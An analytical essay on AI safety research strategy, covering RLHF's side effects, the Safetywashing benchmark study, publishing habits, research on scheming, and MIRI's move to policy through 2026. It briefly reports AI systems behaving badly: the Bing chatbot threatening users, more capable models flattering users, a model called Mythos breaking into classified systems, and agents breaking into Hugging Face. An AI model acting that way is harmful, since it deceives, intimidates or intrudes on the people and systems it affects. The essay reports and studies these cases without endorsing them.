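A capabilities externality is an advance in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. RLHF is the most disputed example, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on the method from 2017 to 2020.

Christiano regarded RLHF as a first step. He expected simple versions to run into trouble when people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and he wanted to work on remedies, such as having other AI systems help people judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in how it might fail. A working version would remove that objection. It would also let researchers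 study real failures instead of predicted ones, and several proposed remedies needed the same machinery.

He thought the harm was small. Companies could have trained chatbots nearly as well by imitation, in which a model copies examples of good answers, and someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, so their accidental contribution to progress should usually be small. He also doubted that a delay would help much. If AI systems had stayed less useful, people would have underestimated them for longer and then invested more suddenly. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones.

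In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Microsoft and Google. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because the only other company working on capabilities with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use. He thought that by the release of GPT-4, if not before, the public would have discovered how good language models had become.

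Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the $10 billion he estimated in new investment was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and because he feared the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so his figures imply that RLHF itself brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

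Nobody can check these figures, but part of the disagreement is testable, which is how well a chatbot trained only by imitation would have done. InstructGPT's success does not settle this, because those models learned from written examples as well as from RLHF. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If that guess is right, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF in a product that hostile users would try to provoke, even if the two methods scored about the same on ordinary tests. But the Bing chatbot also read web pages, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

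How quickly OpenAI's competitors adopted RLHF is better evidence for Habryka. They had to pay for human judges and extra computing, and are unlikely to have done so if imitation had worked as well. Christiano was probably right that somebody would have developed the method eventually, but if so, his work did less good as well as less harm. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF research had told him both that it would not help companies much and that it would not happen without them. Safety researchers probably brought the method into use some years early, which gave them more time to study its failures and companies more time to sell products based on it.

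Christiano conceded that the more advanced methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He had thought they would start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods better suited to small models.

### A rule for avoiding side effects

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed that safety researchers leave general capabilities to everyone else and choose work that improves safety relative to capabilities. They wanted researchers to measure general capabilities before and after applying a method and show that these had not improved, rather than decide by intuition whether a project qualified.

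A simple formula expresses the idea:

extra safety = Δs − k × Δc.

Here Δs is the gain on a safety test, Δc is the gain in general capabilities, and k is the safety gain that usually comes with one point of capability. If k is 2, a method that adds six points of safety and three of capability has added no extra safety, because a three-point gain in capability usually brings six points of safety anyway. A method that adds four points of safety without changing capabilities has added four points of extra safety.

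Hendrycks and Woodside wanted a rule that would be safe for thousands of researchers to follow. One careful group might be able to judge when a risky advance is worth making, but a whole field that calls capabilities work "safety" could do a lot of damage. Christiano worried instead that a safety community that avoided everything useful might end up doing no engineering, and would then have trouble putting its own ideas into practice.

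The rule also makes adoption harder, since a company has less reason to use a method that does not improve its product. The conflict is only partial, because companies also want chatbots that resist misuse and keep their good behaviour after fine-tuning, and neither requires a more capable model. Tests of general capabilities would also miss much of the harm Habryka described. RLHF could leave a model's score on mathematics questions unchanged and still make the model far easier to sell, which would attract investors and rivals.

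### Safety scores that rise with capabilities

Hendrycks later helped apply the same thinking to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which asks whether they measure anything that general capability tests do not. If a safety score rises whenever a company trains a larger model, the company can present an ordinary advance as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

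They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability tests, including MMLU. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This single number, the capabilities score, captured 71 per cent of the variation between models. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

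ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the last two, ρ is 0.8, or 80 per cent.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40 per cent low. They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model.

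| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
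| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting attack text written by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Hendrycks had led the work on ETHICS, which did poorly in the study, but he had also worked on MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which did well. The negative figures are the most worrying for safety, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help an attacker.

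Two measures of calibration can differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. In a simplified form, the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. A model that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09, and one that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first model appears much better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated.

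Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a safety method on a single model, which keeps capabilities roughly constant. Ren and colleagues doubted that such practices last once a test becomes popular. BBQ, a bias test, includes one part that was meant only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety.

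A property can be important even if its correlation is high. If larger models really do become more truthful, that is good news, and safety researchers can work on something else. Nor is a low correlation enough to make a test good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The 40 per cent threshold is also rough, because with only 26 models a measured value of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70. And the models date from 2024 or earlier, before companies trained most of their systems to reason at length and act as agents. Repeating the calculation on current models would show whether the same tests still fail.

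### What automated metrics leave out

In Silva and Oduro's collection of published papers, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69 per cent of ethics papers. Only 1.1 per cent of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10.5 per cent of ethics papers, and 0.8 per cent use evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8 per cent.

The 94 per cent figure does not show that the papers measure the wrong thing. Several of the tests least tied to capabilities, including GCG, are automated, while Chatbot Arena uses human votes and has a correlation of 62 per cent. Silva and Oduro also did not report the figure for machine learning as a whole. It may be just as high, so the 94 per cent may reflect the field's general habits rather than anything specific to safety.

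The shortage of studies with people is a clearer loss, because some safety questions are about people. Research on scalable oversight is about whether a person can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Silva and Oduro counted 113 papers on it, but only about 24 human studies across all safety topics. Even if all 24 concerned oversight, about four in five oversight papers would not include a human study. The true number of human studies may be higher, since Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts. Human studies are slow and expensive, while a researcher who uses the QuALITY benchmark instead can get a result the same day. By Ren and colleagues' measure, that result would mostly show how capable the model is.

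### A forecast from 2023

The need to publish can also determine which problems researchers study. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *We should prepare for a larger representation of academia*, a commenter called zoop argued that serious AI conferences mostly accept papers that show something works or use theory to explain something already observed. Students and their supervisors need such papers, so zoop expected them to work on current systems, for example by stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs. Zoop doubted that anyone could publish enough for a dissertation on how to align a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity. Another commenter, Linch, expected academics who took up AI safety to favour interpretability and robustness to attack.

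Silva and Oduro's counts largely bear this out. About 85 per cent of their safety papers appeared in 2024 and 2025, after the forecasts.

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Withstanding attacks | 127 | 5.8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
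| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 2 | 0.1% |

Linch's topics (interpretability and the two kinds of work on attacks) make up 60 per cent of the papers. Zoop was right about chatbots but did not mention interpretability, the largest topic. The counts include papers by company researchers, so they are not a pure test of a forecast about universities. Each paper also counts toward only one main topic, though some interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to detect deception.

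Mainstream venues have taken up some of the harder questions they were predicted to avoid. One example is scalable oversight, which concerns systems that people cannot fully judge. Another is the first paper on emergent misalignment, which ICML accepted and which dealt with a model's general character. Zoop's doubts about funding have proved less accurate, since the British government's Alignment Project now pays for theoretical work on alignment.

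Linch also questioned whether near-term work was a poor substitute, arguing that getting AI agents to do reliably what their trainers want would be "a huge win", even if it left open whose values they should serve. A less hopeful commenter expected most academic safety research to be easy, short-sighted and sometimes harmful, but thought that 0.05 per cent of it, or one paper in 2,000, might prove critical because universities employ so many people. At that rate, Silva and Oduro's whole collection would contain about one such paper. The commenter therefore wanted safety organisations to set up a way to find these papers, and to spend their own money on projects that mainstream funders would reject.

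### The cost of staying apart

Researchers who do not need conference papers can choose harder problems, and many in the safety non-profits have done so. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) recounted the reasons such people gave him in conversation for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, such as being too busy, which were described earlier. He called his account stylised, so it does not show how common each reason is. He half-seriously concluded that funders should pay only people who produce work that outsiders can assess.

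He also suggested a less flattering explanation. A group that does not publish is safe from more skilled competitors, and newcomers have to go through it to enter the subject. He did not accuse anyone of planning this. One commenter replied that the work was free to read on public forums, and another said that people probably just found academic writing tedious and so exaggerated the burden.

Another commenter on *Publish or perish* argued that researchers will tend to publish too little, even when they judge honestly whether a paper is worth the trouble, because the person who writes up a result does all the work while most of the benefit goes to other people. The commenter added that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly show that someone else had already done the same thing. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* makes the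 related point that people who know they will publish check their findings more carefully.

A safety researcher who draws on neuroscience defended staying out of academic publishing. For some projects, he wrote, preparing results for a conference would cut the real research by half or more, especially if it changed what people chose to study. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on his safety work in two years, but he wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them questions, and believed that more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the time on papers. The reply was that few people seek outside criticism so actively, and that his doctorate helped strangers take him seriously. Several people in the discussion favoured preprints as a compromise.

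Isolation also affects who judges the work. Transformer reports that researchers, donors and company staff often share offices, friends and homes in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Transformer partly belongs to this circle, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving. It acknowledges that close ties make the work faster, but argues that they also concentrate research on a few favoured ideas.

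### The chimpanzee comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes what isolation may have done to research on scheming, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some psychologists reported that apes could combine signs into sentences. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University had hoped to show this with a chimpanzee named Nim, but after studying recordings of the lessons he concluded that Nim mostly repeated signs the teachers had just made.

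Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same faults in research on scheming: researchers attribute human traits to AI systems too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a small, "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers, and that people who already fear AI may read too much into odd behaviour. They want better studies and do not dismiss the risk.

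Part of the criticism is easy to answer. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can deceive someone, which is worth knowing if the harm would be severe. But a single case can't show how often models deceive people or whether the model had a goal. Researchers can answer those questions by using control groups and measuring rates over many runs, as Betley and colleagues did for emergent misalignment.

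Publishing in the mainstream may not have prevented the problem. Only 14 papers on scheming and deception reached the leading conferences in six years, so few of their referees have had the chance to review such work. But ape-language researchers worked at universities and published in leading journals, and that did not protect them. Terrace changed his mind because he had recordings to check. Safety researchers can allow the same kind of check by releasing full records of what their models did, whether or not they submit a paper.

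### When each cost is the larger

Capabilities externalities are most serious when a safety method removes an obstacle to selling AI products and few other people are trying to remove it. If several companies are already close to a solution, a safety researcher who holds back delays them very little. Misleading scores do most harm when a company compares a new model with an old one, because capabilities will have changed too, and much less when a researcher compares the same model before and after applying a safety method.

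How much safety research loses when researchers choose publishable problems depends on who they are. Research on deception loses nothing when a student moves from computer vision to attacks on chatbots, but it loses a researcher when an expert on deception switches to the same topic. The loss also depends on how far present systems are from dangerous ones. When models were far from dangerous, work on them could miss most of what mattered. As models become capable of deception and serious cyberattacks, researchers can study more of the hard questions on existing systems.

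Safety researchers lose least by staying apart from the mainstream field when outsiders can check a result without knowing its authors, as they can a mathematical proof, and no other field has worked on the problem. The loss is greatest when the evidence needs interpretation or the methods already exist elsewhere. Suppose writing for conferences halves a group's output, from six studies a year to three. If three of the six would have been mistaken or already known, and preparing for review prevents such failures, the group loses nothing by publishing. If only one of the six would have failed, the group gives up two sound studies a year, and its three papers have to influence enough outsiders to make up for them.

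## Would the effort do more in politics and public outreach?

A safety organisation that writes papers for outsiders hopes that changing their minds will make AI safer. In 2011, some participants in a short course on rational thinking tried to estimate how much good such papers would do. They did not compare papers with political work, but their critics raised most of the difficulties such a comparison must address.

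### The price of a persuaded researcher

Their model appeared on LessWrong in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes advanced AI possible, and that humanity will survive only if that researcher takes safety seriously. They also assumed that many researchers who ignore blog posts would change their minds if computer-science journals carried plenty of good papers on safety. Each dollar spent on such papers then reduces the risk of extinction by

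A × R / (100 × C),

where A is the risk from AI, R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, and C is the cost of one paper. The post's author put A at 10 per cent, R at 30 per cent and C at $100,000, roughly what it costs to employ a graduate student for a year. On those figures, 100 papers cost $10 million and reduce the risk by three percentage points, or 3 in a billion per dollar. With 7 billion people alive, that comes to 21 expected lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", so its author made a tenfold slip and understated the result.

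The author was suspicious of even the smaller figure, but thought safety papers would still be exceptionally good value unless that figure was at least 1,000 times too high.

Yudkowsky objected that a researcher can take safety seriously without knowing how to build a safe AI, which might require completely different methods. The best outcome might be that the researcher gives up, and the next one in line would then build the dangerous version. If 30 per cent of researchers would give up, an average of 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7) would do so before the first one who would not. If each withdrawal delays the dangerous system by a year, persuasion would delay it by about five months on average, and the eventual risk would stay the same unless someone used that time to design a safe one. Yudkowsky added that if persuasion were enough, he would put nearly all his effort into public relations and academia.

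The commenter GuySrinivasan tried to quantify this objection. He allowed a small chance that nobody else would have the key idea in time, and otherwise counted the delay as a fraction of 50 years. This left about 9 per cent of the original benefit. He also guessed that most of the persuaded researchers would agree that safety mattered without acting carefully enough. He estimated that care would work half the time for 2 per cent of them, a tenth of the time for 10 per cent, and about 1 per cent of the time for the rest, an average of about 3 per cent.

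Shulman doubted that the first researcher to finish would be a random draw from the field. Companies and armies compete, so projects that skimp on safety may finish first. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers are careful and work at half the speed of the others. The chance that a careful one finishes first is then (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18 per cent, instead of the 30 per cent a random draw would give. Shulman also thought it very optimistic to assume that careful researchers always succeed in making their AI safe. In the table, the assumed success rate is one in ten.

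| Version of the model | Expected lives saved per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 21 | 5 cents |
| Careful researchers work at half speed | 12 | 8 cents |
| Half speed, and one careful researcher in ten succeeds | 1.2 | 81 cents |
| GuySrinivasan's discount for delay | 2.0 | 51 cents |
| Both of GuySrinivasan's discounts | 0.06 | $18 |
| Original figures, but a risk of 0.000001 per cent | 0.000002 | $480,000 |

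The best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars, so the papers would still be good value by comparison, even after either critic's discounts. The last row comes from a commenter who asked why anyone should believe in a 10 per cent risk when the post gave no argument for it. This objection matters more than all the others combined, but it applies equally to political work, so it does not help in choosing between the two.

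The choice depends partly on what share of researchers papers would persuade, and the 30 per cent figure was a guess. One commenter asked for a historical example of funding papers to make an academic field pay attention to something. The only suggestion was the tobacco industry, which had funded research to obscure the link between smoking and disease. Later surveys don't strongly support the idea that papers would persuade researchers either. By 2019, most AI researchers already wanted safety to have higher priority, and leading conferences weren't yet publishing many papers on it, so something other than a hundred conference papers had persuaded many of them.

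Some commenters wanted to look beyond researchers. One argued that companies would build advanced AI, so their managers and directors mattered more than their engineers. Another asked for a similar estimate of the value of worldwide safety regulation. Nobody supplied one, and a sceptic replied that governments would probably keep promoting AI rather than ban it.

### From outreach to mathematics

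At the time, MIRI was running an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, which had introduced thousands of people to its ideas. It gave up the conference over the next two years. MIRI (2013) said it was unsure whether more public outreach would do much good, and that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. MIRI planned to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

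MIRI chose mathematics partly because academics took it up more easily than work on strategy. Strategy papers are speculative and depend on assumptions that other researchers may not share. A mathematician can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without believing that it matters to society. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI's posting it. The work was also cheap to try, since a small workshop cost about $5,000. Muehlhauser hoped that some people who came for the mathematics would go on to think about strategy, and he started a reading group for them on Bostrom's forthcoming book about superintelligence.

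MIRI judged in its *2013 in Review* that it had released about as much technical research that year as in all earlier years combined. This showed that it could produce more research and that mathematicians would look at it. But mathematicians were not the people building AI systems, and the programme's best-known result, logical induction, gave machine-learning researchers little to use.

### Who was supposed to rally?

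The October 2013 meeting was six months after this change. According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. The summary says only "people", but MIRI's transcript shows that the participants switched partway through from discussing one group of people to discussing another.

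Karnofsky began with AI researchers such as Steinhardt's colleagues. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions. Szilard and his allies won over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then Albert Einstein, whose letter persuaded President Roosevelt to pay attention. Yudkowsky did not think a president would take such a letter seriously today.

From then on they argued about politicians. Karnofsky said it was not that hard to get powerful people's support once a technology had military implications. Amodei pointed out that NASA takes the risk from asteroids seriously, and believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky replied that some dangers are easier to understand than others. He ranked five from easiest to hardest: asteroids, global warming, engineered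 viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three.

All the examples of successful rallying involved governments, so they were no evidence that machine-learning researchers would change what they worked on. Later events partly supported both sides of the argument about governments. American officials acted in 2026 once AI had become a matter of national security, as Karnofsky had expected. But they were responding to a model that could break into computers, a danger much easier to understand than a machine with subtly wrong goals.

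### From mathematics to politics

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over research. It no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and its own largest research effort, begun in 2017, had mostly failed. The public and officials had also responded to warnings better than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week in 2023. Later that year, the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

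MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Such a halt would answer Yudkowsky's 2011 objection, because it would also bind the next researcher in line. But every country able to build such a system would have to join, and inspectors would need a way to detect cheating. One MIRI researcher disagreed with the new priorities. She expected that, over the next one to three years, influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists would achieve more than regulation.

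The new strategy's largest product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that the authors' interviews had drawn millions of views and that members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. That praise may partly reflect politeness, and MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to judge the book's impact or know how much action would follow.

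MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, compared with about $500,000 a year when Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011. About $3.2 million was for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. Its end-of-year appeal raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million, which suggests many donors were unsure about the new direction. But *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* then reported gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, so his $10 million could have paid for technical research instead.

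### Letters, institutes and voluntary promises

Open letters are among the cheapest forms of outreach. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used one to call for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it divided about $7 million among 37 research teams. The letter contained no requests to governments and had no direct effect on law, but it helped bring new money into safety research.

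Later letters asked for much more. In March 2023 the same institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The leading companies did not pause. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, but no government has imposed such a ban.

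Governments began to act in 2023. In July, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies, including testing by outsiders, as described in Vox's *The AI rules that US policymakers are considering, explained*. In November, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. The letters may have helped, but these steps also followed the release of ChatGPT, and nobody has separated the letters' effect from ChatGPT's.

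A former member of President Biden's technology staff writes in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats* that the second Trump administration quickly dismantled the Biden administration's work on AI governance. The writer thinks the staff had been drafting policy without a mandate, because most Americans did not yet know enough about AI to demand anything. This account implies that the policy work also needed public outreach.

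States made more lasting progress. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the most advanced models, and New York's law requires companies to publish information about their safety measures and disclose breaches. Federal efforts to regulate the safety of these models had produced no wins by June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

The Trump administration changed its position that spring, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* credits Mythos with prompting an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of models before release. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering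 internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. By December the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Date | Event | Effect on law | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on research priorities | None | About $7 million for 37 teams |
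| March 2023 | Letter asking for a pause | None directly | No pause in training |
| July 2023 | Company commitments | None, voluntary | Some demand for outside testing |
| November 2023 | British and American institutes | None directly | New testing teams, later British grants |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | No ban | None visible yet |
| September 2026 | White House accord | None, voluntary | Demand for auditors |

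Until late 2026, national politics in the United States had done more to create testing and fund research than to pass binding federal law. This had little direct effect on which topics researchers chose. For example, a company's agreement to let outsiders test its model does not guarantee anyone a career in safety research.

### The elections of November 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests. Both can be right, because a voter may care a lot about AI and still vote for the same party as before.

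Not all of this concern helped AI safety. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, whose critics worry about electricity, water and noise. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Rejecting a data centre in one town doesn't reduce the danger from a model that a company trains elsewhere.

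Safety campaigners did fight some races directly. Public First, a group funded by Anthropic, Amodei and others, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. The win rates are not comparable, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. In the most expensive contest between the two groups, a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, but he lost.

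Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI early in 2027, possibly with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. But Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, so supporters would have to win over 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that overriding a veto would be very hard at present. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes.

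Congress doesn't need the president's approval to hold hearings, demand documents or question company staff under oath. It can also attach smaller measures to budget or defence bills that a president is reluctant to veto. These powers are enough to extract information and modest concessions, but probably not to slow the development of AI.

### What the same money and people could do

At $100,000 a year for a doctoral student, the $63 million that Public First spent would have paid for 126 students for five years each, and the $15 million it lost on Bores would have paid for 30. But much of this money was never available for students. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that $40 million of Public First's funds came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the rules its competitors will have to follow.

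The 2011 formula can be adapted to politics. Suppose a $63 million campaign raises the chance of a good safety law by one percentage point, and the law would reduce a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent. With 7 billion people at risk, the campaign would save about 0.01 expected lives per dollar, about a fifth of the value of papers after both of GuySrinivasan's discounts. If the campaign raises the chance by ten points, it is worth about twice as much per dollar as the papers. Nobody has measured how much the campaigns of 2026 changed the chance of a law. The figure for papers comes from a time when the field had almost none, and the next safety paper is surely worth less now that leading conferences accept more than a thousand a year.

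Staff are harder to move between the two routes than money. One advocate in Washington counted about 203 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He argued that advocates should outnumber researchers, because governance research only changes anything if someone presents it to a politician. He saw researchers as support staff, who are most useful when they have many colleagues to support, so he wanted as many of them as possible to become advocates.

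His argument is reasonable for people who already write about policy, although he had a stake in the conclusion because he ran an advocacy group that was short of money. It does not apply to technical researchers, whom he left out of his count. A specialist in interpretability may be a poor lobbyist, and he noted that good advocates tend to enjoy contacting large numbers of strangers. Someone who would be mediocre at either job gains little by switching, and someone who is excellent at one should usually stay in it.

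### Credibility, speed and permanence

Outreach could make researchers less willing to listen. Shulman warned in 2011 that heavily publicized bad work can damage a young field and put people off joining it. Another commenter thought that MIRI had already ruined most of its relationships with AI developers, because Yudkowsky had said that everyone would die if one rival project succeeded. Some reviewers called MIRI's 2025 book essential, while others dismissed it. More than half of AI researchers already think that fears about future AI come largely from misunderstanding, so an exaggerated public claim may confirm their view.

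However, there is no sign of a large backlash. In surveys, the share of researchers who wanted safety to get higher priority did not fall after the letters of 2023. These surveys could have missed a loss of respect for particular organisations, since a researcher may want more safety work and still refuse to collaborate with a group that campaigns to ban advanced AI. That is a bigger problem for a group that hopes to recruit researchers than for one that has largely given up on recruiting them, as MIRI has.

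Politics can move very fast once officials want to act. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, and the executive order on reviews followed by early June. That is barely enough time for a doctoral student starting a safety project to read the literature. A law also applies to developers who have never read a safety paper and wouldn't act on one.

But one president can cancel another's orders, and voluntary promises last only as long as companies want to keep them. A statute is harder to repeal, but it is also harder to pass because, as NDTV Profit notes, opponents can block a bill at any one of the several stages it must clear. Nobody can repeal a research result, and RLHF stayed in use through three changes of policy in Washington. However, a published method can become obsolete, and it protects nobody if companies choose not to use it.

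### How each route can help the other

Research gives officials something more specific than a warning. In May 2026 the commentator Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, discussed new tests of Mythos and the administration's reluctant move towards supervising such models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, estimated that Mythos could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The British government's institute had also tested the model. These reports may have influenced officials less than their own experience did. *Persuasion* quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, which was also a test result, though not one produced for a conference.

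Most of the research that politicians use is not the kind that mainstream conferences publish. Leading conferences have published very few papers on dangerous capabilities, yet measurements of those capabilities have been central to American policy since the spring of 2026. A safety organisation therefore can't assume that one project will influence both politicians and machine-learning researchers. A report that a model can break into a bank may alarm a senator without giving researchers a method to build on. Conferences may also publish new ways of interpreting models that mean nothing to politicians.

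Researchers can also influence politics through the companies they work for. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after the New York primary, amid strong objections from the company's employees. Someone who looked only at what those employees published might have thought it pointless to persuade them.

Incidents have probably moved politicians more than research or campaigning. Wiblin thinks that support for action in Congress grew mainly because of a much-publicised resignation and the attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. He expects that Congress will need another shock before it can overcome a veto, and wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. MIRI's governance team has already drafted an international agreement. Technical researchers can also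 prepare by developing tests that distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, which legislators will need if they want to require safe systems after a disaster.

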